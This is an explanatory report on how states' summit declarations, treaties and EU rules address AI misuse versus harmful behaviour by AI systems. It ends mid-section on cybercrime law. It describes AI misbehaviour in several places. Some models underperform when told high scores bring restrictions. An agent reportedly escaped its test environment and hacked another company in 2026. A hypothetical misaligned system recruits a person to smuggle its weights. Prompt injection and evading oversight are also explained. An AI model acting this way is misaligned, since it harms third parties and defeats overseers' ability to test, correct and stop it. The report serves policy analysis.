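# What states have agreed about AI misuse by people and about harmful behaviour by AI systems

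## What is the difference between misuse of AI and harmful behaviour by an AI system?

Since 2023 governments have negotiated a growing number of international texts on the risks of artificial intelligence: summit declarations, United Nations resolutions, a few treaties, and some understandings between the United States and China. Most of them concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, program, plan and answer questions across many subjects. The texts address two kinds of harm: damage that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, and damage that a system causes without anyone wanting it. Governments have agreed on more about the first kind than the second. Judging how much more requires careful use of terms, because officials, companies and researchers often use the same ones for different things.

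### Misuse, accident, misalignment, loss of control

Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, whether they act alone, for a state, or for a non-state group such as a terrorist or criminal organisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines misuse more narrowly, counting only what a user does against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company deciding who may access its models, but it works poorly for diplomacy because it excludes a government's attack on a neighbour's power grid using a system the government built for that purpose.

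Harmful behaviour by an AI system is behaviour that causes harm no user or developer intended. Some of this harm is accidental. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind give the example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is more troubling, because the system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. The researchers separate the two by asking whether the system "knew" that its developer would object, though they concede that this stretches the word "know" a long way. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. A confident wrong answer may come from missing information, or from training that rewarded the model for sounding right.

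Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Most misaligned behaviour never leads to this outcome. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign to show compliance with EU law, covers any risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignored its operators' stop command for an hour would arguably meet the European definition but fall well short of the report's.

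Legislators are already addressing loss of control, although experts have not settled what it means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, a bill in the US Senate and the European code. Apollo Research, which produced the playbook, says policymakers still lack a shared understanding of the term.

### Three classes of risk

The best-known international classification comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that grew out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise its writers, though the governments do not have to endorse what the writers conclude. The 2026 edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes:

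- **Malicious use** takes in AI-generated content for fraud and other crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** are failures of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. This class has two parts, reliability failures and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** arise from the way AI changes a society as people adopt it, for instance through lost jobs or through a habit of leaving decisions to machines.

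The first class is another name for misuse, and the second is harmful behaviour by AI systems. The third, systemic risk, can arise without malicious intent or a malfunction, and it mostly falls outside the question of who or what does the harm. The term is also confusing because EU law uses it differently, to mean a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models and large enough to affect the whole European market. The *Code of Practice* therefore lists both weapons assistance and loss of control as systemic risks.

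The malfunction category includes both a chatbot that invents a legal precedent and a system that nobody can shut down. Grouping them is reasonable, since nobody intended either, but a government can sincerely promise to deal with AI malfunctions while thinking only of errors like the chatbot's.

### Harm without malice

An AI system can act against its developers' wishes without being hostile to them or conscious. This usually happens because developers cannwrite down everything they want, so during training they reward the system for something they can measure, and it learns to produce whatever earns the reward. Researchers call this goal misspecification. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training a system on people's feedback made it better at convincing them that its answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often.

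A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference by watching it until the coin moved. Specialists call this goal misgeneralisation.

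Bengio and colleagues use "deception" to mean behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They define this and related abilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether the system has experiences.

Official texts make the same distinction. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists "intentional misuse" alongside "unintended issues of control". China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns that AI's self-accelerating trend could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Such texts seldom mention AI systems that act maliciously. The glossary of the *Code of Practice* is a rare exception. It defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems, and gives as one example a model that copies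 its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage.

Company researchers use words that suggest intent more freely. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by which actor has "bad intent" and describe the misaligned system as an adversary. This habit comes from computer security, where engineers plan for an untrustworthy insider so that their safeguards will hold if everything else fails. Using these words doesn't require a view about machine minds. Still, the milder phrase "issues of control" is useful in diplomacy, because a delegate can sign a sentence containing it without having to defend at home the idea that a computer can have bad intentions.

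### Capability and propensity

A system's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its propensities are what it tends to do unasked. The European code lists fourteen capabilities that can create serious risk, including offensive hacking, help with weapons, long-range planning and evading human oversight. It separately lists ten propensities, including misalignment with human intent, a tendency to invent information, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests.

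Misuse requires only that an AI system be capable of the harmful task, because the human user supplies the purpose. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A model deployed as a customer-service chatbot with no access to outside computers has few such opportunities, whatever its propensity, but the same model would have many if it had full use of a cloud computing account.

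The two properties call for different tests. To measure a dangerous capability, an examiner gives the system a hard task and sees how well it does. Measuring a propensity requires finding out what the system does when nobody has asked for anything harmful and, ideally, when it does not appear to be under observation. The second condition has become hard to meet because models now often recognise when they are being tested. This can affect capability results too. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

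Measures against harmful behaviour by AI systems may increase the risk of misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to commit murder. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI agents with general, human-like intelligence. They regard both misalignment and misuse as potentially catastrophic and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although developers could in principle find techniques that do not. If they are right, governments cannot assume that an agreement on one problem will also address the other.

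### Four cases

If a criminal persuades a chatbot to help him build a weapon, that is a clear case of misuse. He wanted the harm, the system did as he asked, and criminal law applies to him much as it would if he had used a library. The developer's responsibility is less certain. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. National law determines whether a company that skipped this step would share the blame.

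A model that gives a patient wrong medical advice, when nobody meant any harm, is just as clear a case of harmful behaviour by an AI system. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions that researchers put to them. Responsibility would fall on the developer, or on the hospital or doctor who relied on the answer, under the ordinary rules on defective products and professional negligence, though courts may struggle with the details.

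Suppose a user gives a harmless job to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little or no human oversight. Partway through, the agent hits an obstacle and breaks into another organisation's computers to get what it needs. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agent used illegitimate means for an innocent aim, which makes this misalignment and a fair example of what the European drafters mean by lawlessness. It is much harder to say who should be held responsible. Laws against hacking commonly require intent, but the user asked for nothing illegal and the developer did not order a break-in. A victim could sue for negligence over the access that people had given the agent, or over poor testing. Bengio and colleagues treat liability for agents as an open problem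 for policymakers, and a harder one when several agents act together and investigators cannot tell where the failure began.

The agent's case becomes mixed when a person is also at fault. A user may have told the agent to get the job done at any cost, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read, which is known as prompt injection. In an attack like this, the agent acts against its own user, but the attacker is guilty of misuse because they intended the harm. An AI system can also be the one that starts the harm and involves a person. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights.

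In the last case, a state orders a cyberattack and has an AI system carry it out. This is misuse, and under the general international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, whatever tools they use. The difficulty is usually proof. The case becomes mixed if the system exceeds its orders and, for example, disables hospitals in a third country that no officer had chosen as targets. The state would find it hard to deny responsibility for the result, but a ban on ordering attacks against hospitals would not have prevented it.

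If an AI agent commits a hostile act that no government ordered, the country it targets may be unable, at least at first, to distinguish the act from an attack by another state. It may then retaliate against a government that ordered nothing. Alpert's *US v China*, a commentary in The Straits Times, raises this concern about hostile acts by AI systems without a political decision behind them.

### Two readings of "human control"

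Many official texts call for human control or human oversight of AI, but these terms have two meanings that drafters do not always separate. They can mean that the people who use AI must take the decision themselves, or must supervise the system and answer for the result. They can also mean that the system must be one that people can successfully understand, correct or stop when they try.

EU law places duties on both the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. A written procedure for an employee to check the output does not satisfy this if the product makes checking impossible. Article 26(2) obliges the organisation that uses the system to appoint overseers with the competence, training and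 authority for the work. The European Commission's summary of *Article 14* also covers both safeguards built into the product and controls that the user applies, and warns against relying too heavily on the system's output. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports on an amendment that took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. Article 14 now applies from December 2027 to some systems and from August 2028 to others.

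The duty on people provides most of the protection against misuse and careless delegation. Under it, an officer must not hand over a decision, and a court has someone to hold responsible. It does very little against a system that evades oversight, since even a conscientious supervisor can't stop a system if the stop button has no effect. It is also harder for a government to promise another country that a system will stay correctable than to promise that people will do their duty. It can order its officials to keep a decision in human hands, but it needs tests that work to show that a system will stay correctable. A sentence in favour of human control may therefore commit its signatories to much less than it seems to, and the reader has to check each time whether they meant the duty on people or the property of the system.

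### How firmly a text binds

The strength of a government's commitment depends on the kind of document as well as the wording. A declaration is a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. Its verbs usually show this, as when the governments at Bletchley "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". Breaking such a promise damages a government's reputation and perhaps other governments' trust in it. A resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, carries the weight of a much larger body, but on a subject like AI it is a recommendation. A treaty legally binds only the states that join it, normally by ratifying it at home, so the countries that matter most can stay out. A readout, which is one government's own published account of a diplomatic meeting, carries the least weight. Two readouts of the same conversation may differ, and without a joint text there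 is no way to settle which is right.

What states can agree on also depends on procedure. Under a consensus rule, the chair puts forward a text and it passes without a vote if no state objects. A state with doubts can stay silent and let the text through, but a single formal objection blocks it, so negotiators tend to weaken the wording until the most reluctant government can accept it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, work under this rule. In the General Assembly, a lone objector can only force a vote, which it will probably lose.

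## What have the AI summit declarations said about each kind of risk?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each ended with a text that has no legal force. The Bletchley and Seoul texts name both misuse and the danger of AI systems escaping human control. The Paris and New Delhi texts name neither, although far more countries signed them.

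### Both risks at Bletchley

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that substantial risks may come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed both risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They ranked neither risk above the other, and warned of harm that could be catastrophic and "either deliberate or unintentional".

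China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. They have not both signed any later summit text that mentions loss of control, so the Bletchley sentence on it is the best evidence from the summits that the two governments can accept the idea in writing.

The detail is less balanced. In the declaration, which the UK government published, the signatories express special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and mention disinformation. Most readers will associate those fields with deliberate misuse by people, though an AI system could also cause harm in them unprompted. The signatories give no examples of control problems, such as a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists shutdown.

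The governments promised to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop policies that could differ with national circumstances. They said that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to prevent both misuse and issues of control. No government committed to testing a model before its release or to telling the others when a model went wrong. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

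### Seoul's two paragraphs on severe risk

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, which the Australian government published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a short declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. Both often mention safety, but not misuse or loss of control. The substantive discussion of these risks is in the Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed the following day.

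In paragraph 1.3 of that statement, which deals with misuse, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is narrower than Bletchley. It leaves out cyberattacks and states that use AI in their own weapons programmes. The paragraph rests on existing law, which applies whether or not a terrorist had help from a chatbot. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

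In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognised that severe risks could also come from AI systems themselves, through a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". For example, a model might get round its safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or replicate and adapt itself without explicit human permission. Because it includes "propensity", the paragraph covers how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

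In paragraph 1.4, the ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, which is strong wording for a diplomatic text. In the same sentence, they noted the importance of gathering more empirical data on these models, but they did not make prevention conditional on having that data. They cited no treaty in the paragraph, but proposed to work with developers on safeguards.

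However, "acknowledge" is a weak verb, and this is largely how the two paragraphs differ. On weapons, the ministers restated obligations that many of their governments already had. On evasion of oversight, they accepted that something must be done but did not say who would do it, by when or to what standard. The statement does point to a technical requirement where it lists "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" among the safeguards for developers to implement, since this describes a property that the system must have. Elsewhere, the statement lists "meaningful human oversight" with general principles such as privacy and accountability, where it could equally mean a duty on the people in charge.

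China attended the Seoul summit but is not among the signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, records that Chinese representatives took part in the safety discussions in person, and gives no reason for the missing signature. The missing signature is therefore poor evidence that China objected to paragraph 1.4. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul list, though the EU signed and Ireland is a member.

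### The refusals in Paris

France's AI Action Summit, in February 2025, had a wider agenda than the earlier summits. The priorities in its final statement include access to AI for poorer countries, open models, competition, jobs, energy use and international governance. The statement mentions safety in several lists of desirable qualities and discusses it in part of one short paragraph. In that paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They also promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

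The word "risks" occurs in the statement only in connection with information integrity. That covers fake videos and propaganda, so the statement touches on one form of misuse. It contains nothing on weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment or loss of control.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with an early list of signatories, which has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported 60 national governments plus the two organisations, but seems to have counted the organisations twice. China and India signed, while the United Kingdom and the United States declined.

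Explaining why Britain did not sign, a government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reported that the prime minister's office denied Britain was following the American lead.

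The American reasons are less certain, because the US government gave none officially. LBC mentioned reports that American officials disliked the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, described wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. The Law Gazette concluded that the two allies had refused to sign for apparently opposite reasons, with Britain finding the statement too vague.

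According to RUSI, several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, all Bletchley signatories, are missing from the early list, but a government may be missing only because it was slow to reply.

The statement did not address loss of control, so the refusals were not a dispute about that subject. Britain said it objected on national security grounds and did not mention systems that escape their operators.

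### A longer list of names in New Delhi

India held the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI *Impact* Summit. The full text of its declaration, which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "misuse", "risk", "harm", "safety", "oversight" or "control". The closest of its seven themes, or "chakras", to AI risk is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under it, the signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and policies that enable innovation while serving the public interest.

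"Security" could include protection against criminals who misuse AI, or it could mean only protecting AI systems from hackers. The declaration does not specify which, but states that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration. On security, the declaration uses it for the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries may use. Leading AI companies made separate voluntary promises at the summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two, one to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and one to test those systems better in under-represented languages. Better testing may make a chatbot more reliable for a Tamil speaker, but neither promise is aimed at weapons assistance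 or at systems that evade oversight.

Reports give different numbers of signatories, mostly because governments kept joining. On 21 February the total was 88. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as counting 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), bringing the final total to 91 signatories, 89 of them countries. The embassy's list has only 89 signatories because it omits Costa Rica and Guatemala. The two organisations on it are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

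The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Iran. Compared with the earlier texts, it has the most signatories and the least to say about either risk:

| Text | Date | Signatories | On misuse | On AI systems' own behaviour | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US; New Zealand joined later | "Intentional misuse", with concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Unintended issues of control" | Study shared risks; develop national policies; support a research network |
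| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | "Capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; misalignment | Act consistently with weapons treaties; work with developers on safeguards; propose risk thresholds |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on an early list, including China but not the US or UK | Risks to "information integrity" only | Nothing | Continue work on information integrity and transparency |
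| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations, including China and the US | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary platforms, guidelines and principles |

### Was the broader agenda a retreat?

RUSI reported that many people who work on AI safety had come to Paris expecting a change of priorities but also some respect for what had begun at Bletchley, and left disappointed. After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed risks including loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". None of this appeared in the official outcome. Some policymakers complained to Nolan that the event had felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

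The drafting history helps to explain what Brakel saw. The revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which the Council circulated to its members on 10 February, already contained the final wording on security. Negotiators had settled that paragraph before the summit opened, so conversations in the corridors were unlikely to change it.

The organisers wanted the summit to spread the benefits of AI more widely. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw said the summit's achievement was that all the participants had accepted the goal of "democratising" AI resources, so that the technology reaches everyone in society. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. For a government with no share of that infrastructure, the pressing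 danger may be that it cannot get the technology, or that a foreign supplier will cut it off.

"Control" had a different sense in this debate than at Bletchley, where the worry was that an AI system might not respond when people tried to turn it off. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New Delhi summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He was talking about dependence on foreign suppliers who might withdraw their service.

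In Paris, President Macron also favoured cutting red tape, but he argued that AI needed rules if people were to trust it, DW reported.

Access and development had been on the agenda from the start. The Bletchley signatories wrote of bridging the digital divide, and the Seoul ministers gave innovation and inclusivity a section each while keeping two paragraphs on severe risks. A broad agenda therefore explains why later hosts added subjects, but not why the sentences on misuse and control disappeared. A likelier reason is the number and variety of governments that had to accept the wording. In New Delhi, the hosts needed a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all endorse, at a time when the White House's science adviser was publicly rejecting centralised oversight of AI. Even so, the Bletchley signatories named both risks, and they included the United States and China,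 so wide membership alone does not prevent a declaration from naming them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful about the New Delhi summit. He told Nolan it was a good sign that the companies had made any commitments at all, and he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

### Control returns outside the summits

Later in 2026, smaller groups of governments returned to the subject before the next summit. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The call cites capable AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, a concern about the systems' own behaviour.

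Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the call's central demand, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This could again mean either a duty on people or a property of the system. The incidents the leaders mention suggest they were thinking at least partly of the system. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN member states to explore a new international institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

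France and Britain did join a declaration that Macron put together seven weeks later, on 9 November, at a meeting of leaders and AI executives at the Élysée Palace. The text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), again covers both misuse and loss of control, as the Bletchley declaration did, but in more detail. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular focus on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework is also meant to address risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

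AI companies signed it alongside governments, and they made the firmest promise on control. They committed to put in place fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. Because this commitment concerns the system itself, it is more useful against loss of control than a general sentence about human responsibility. However, it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it would not cover a copy of an open model that someone else had downloaded. It also includes no test of whether the mechanisms work. The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents" and of exploring a cooperation mechanism.

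The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories of the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak.

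### The missing thresholds

At Seoul, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless mitigated, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. They also suggested criteria for assessing a model, including its capabilities and propensities, the strength of its safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the setting in which people deploy it.

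The British government announced this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, with a headline that 27 nations had committed to work together on severe AI risks. The ministers themselves wrote more cautiously of a plan to collaborate and an "ambition of developing proposals". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, distinguished the governments' task from that of the 16 companies that had signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. Those companies were to set limits beyond which they would not release their own models.

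The deadline passed, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains a threshold or a new date for agreeing one. Officials may have drafted proposals in private, but none reached a summit text. The leaders behind the September 2026 call do want an institution that can convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they left the choice of thresholds to later negotiations. The November declaration does not set any either, and Stanciuc noted that its signatories had agreed no shared risk limits.

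Thresholds for misuse would probably have been easier to write. Governments could define one by how much a model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, which specialists could measure in trials. A threshold for a model's propensity to evade oversight would be harder to write, because models can often recognise when they are being tested. Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, governments have not agreed even on thresholds for misuse.

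### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit.

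Safety is back among the main aims of the 2027 Geneva summit, though the phrase "safe use" emphasises the people who use AI, and the published plans mention neither misuse nor loss of control. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants stable and effective processes for international dialogue and described Geneva as building on all four earlier summits. The hosts have deliberately kept the framework open to new developments. They also plan preparatory meetings, called the "Road to Geneva", where governments can ask for loss of control to be included in a summit text again.

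## Which binding laws already cover misuse, and do any cover AI systems that act on their own?

The summit declarations create no legal duties, but older treaties do. Several of these treaties cover AI misuse without mentioning AI, because they forbid a weapon or a crime whatever tool the offender uses. They are poorly suited to harm that an AI system does without being asked, because most of them require a person or a state to have intended wrongdoing. The main binding rules on that problem are the European Union's, and lawyers disagree about whether they apply while a company is still testing a model.

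### Weapons treaties that never mention AI

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 member states. It prohibits them from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling or using biological weapons, according to a summary in The Washington Times (2025). Article I applies to germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus designed with AI for an attack.

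The convention binds governments, not individuals, but Article IV requires each government to "prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory. Because Article IV applies regardless of who carries out those activities, the duty might even cover an automated laboratory that made a dangerous pathogen without being told to, though no state has yet had to argue this.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds 193 states. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine. Members must make violations a crime for anyone on their territory and for their own citizens abroad. An international organisation in The Hague inspects chemical plants to check compliance, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

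Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, binds every UN member, including states that joined neither of the two conventions. Governments must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must outlaw attempts by those actors to obtain them, and must control the related materials. The committee that oversees the resolution has a mandate until November 2032. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority. A terrorist who uses a chatbot fits that definition, but an AI system acting alone would fit only if "entity" could mean software, which is an unlikely reading of a text from 2004.

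None of these instruments expressly requires a government to make AI companies test their models or block dangerous requests. A government could decide that effective controls must now include such measures, but another could decide otherwise without clearly breaking the law.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to strengthen it since 2022 in a working group that decides by consensus. At the group's August 2026 session, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, said that the use of AI to design new viruses was creating new security challenges. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had by then agreed 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions. The United States has queried references to "legally-binding" verification, and Iran and Russia have raised objections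 in recent sessions. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Agreement on the draft would still not produce inspections, because the draft only proposes another working group to develop verification measures.

### The American proposal to verify the ban with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This surprised diplomats because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, after years of negotiation, and had resisted the idea since. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats the remark as a political opening and notes that Russia called it "brilliant". Under the proposal, inspectors would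 use AI as a tool, which might include searching public information for signs of a secret weapons programme. The proposal would not regulate AI itself.

Little came of the proposal. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the government published no plan. On 15 December 2025, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva, advertised in UNODA's flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). He suggested using AI to help governments complete the reports they exchange on their biological activities, to flag worrying research and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, although it had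 earlier praised the proposal.

The US government may also lack the staff to pursue the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, summarising a Washington Post article, reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden presidency and now relies on a handful of people, one of them part-time.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* raises a more basic objection. AI could help the convention's members collect and compare information, but it cannot create a verification system that they have not agreed to or analyse records that a government refuses to hand over.

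Some experts doubt that anyone could verify the ban, with or without AI. The equipment that makes a medicine can also make a weapon, so an inspector may be unable to tell which it is for. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary from a US group that works against nuclear and biological threats, says the AI company Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its own users. In one case its model gave a user information because the user's stated aim was to weaken a pathogen, though the same work could have contributed to a weapon. Anthropic could read the whole conversation, while a foreign inspector would usually have much less evidence.

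Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and bioweapons "disconnected from reality". He argues that arms control began in earnest after the Cuban missile crisis gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same fear. China and Russia, he adds, do not seem willing to discuss the risks of AI seriously. Each additional participant would make agreement harder, but an agreement without China would be worth little, and China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. Lewis also thinks AI changes less than people suppose, because biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker.

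The political argument is stronger than the one about usefulness. The danger of infecting its own side gives an army a reason to avoid these weapons, but it may not deter a small group that doesn't care whether it survives. Lewis also counts only two past attacks, leaving out Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001.

His objections also apply more to a formal treaty than to cooperation in general. The American research institute RAND (2026) proposed nine safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks, including having suppliers screen their customers and sharing warnings about misuse. It found that several of them lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Governments could coordinate on these safeguards without first working out how to inspect each other's laboratories.

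### Hacking laws and the missing intent

The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its parties to make hacking, interference with data and related acts crimes under their own laws, and to help each other investigate them. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it by July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. By September the database listed 95 signatories, including the EU, China and Russia. The United States has not signed, and its State Department told The Record at the time of the Hanoi ceremony that it was still reviewing the treaty.

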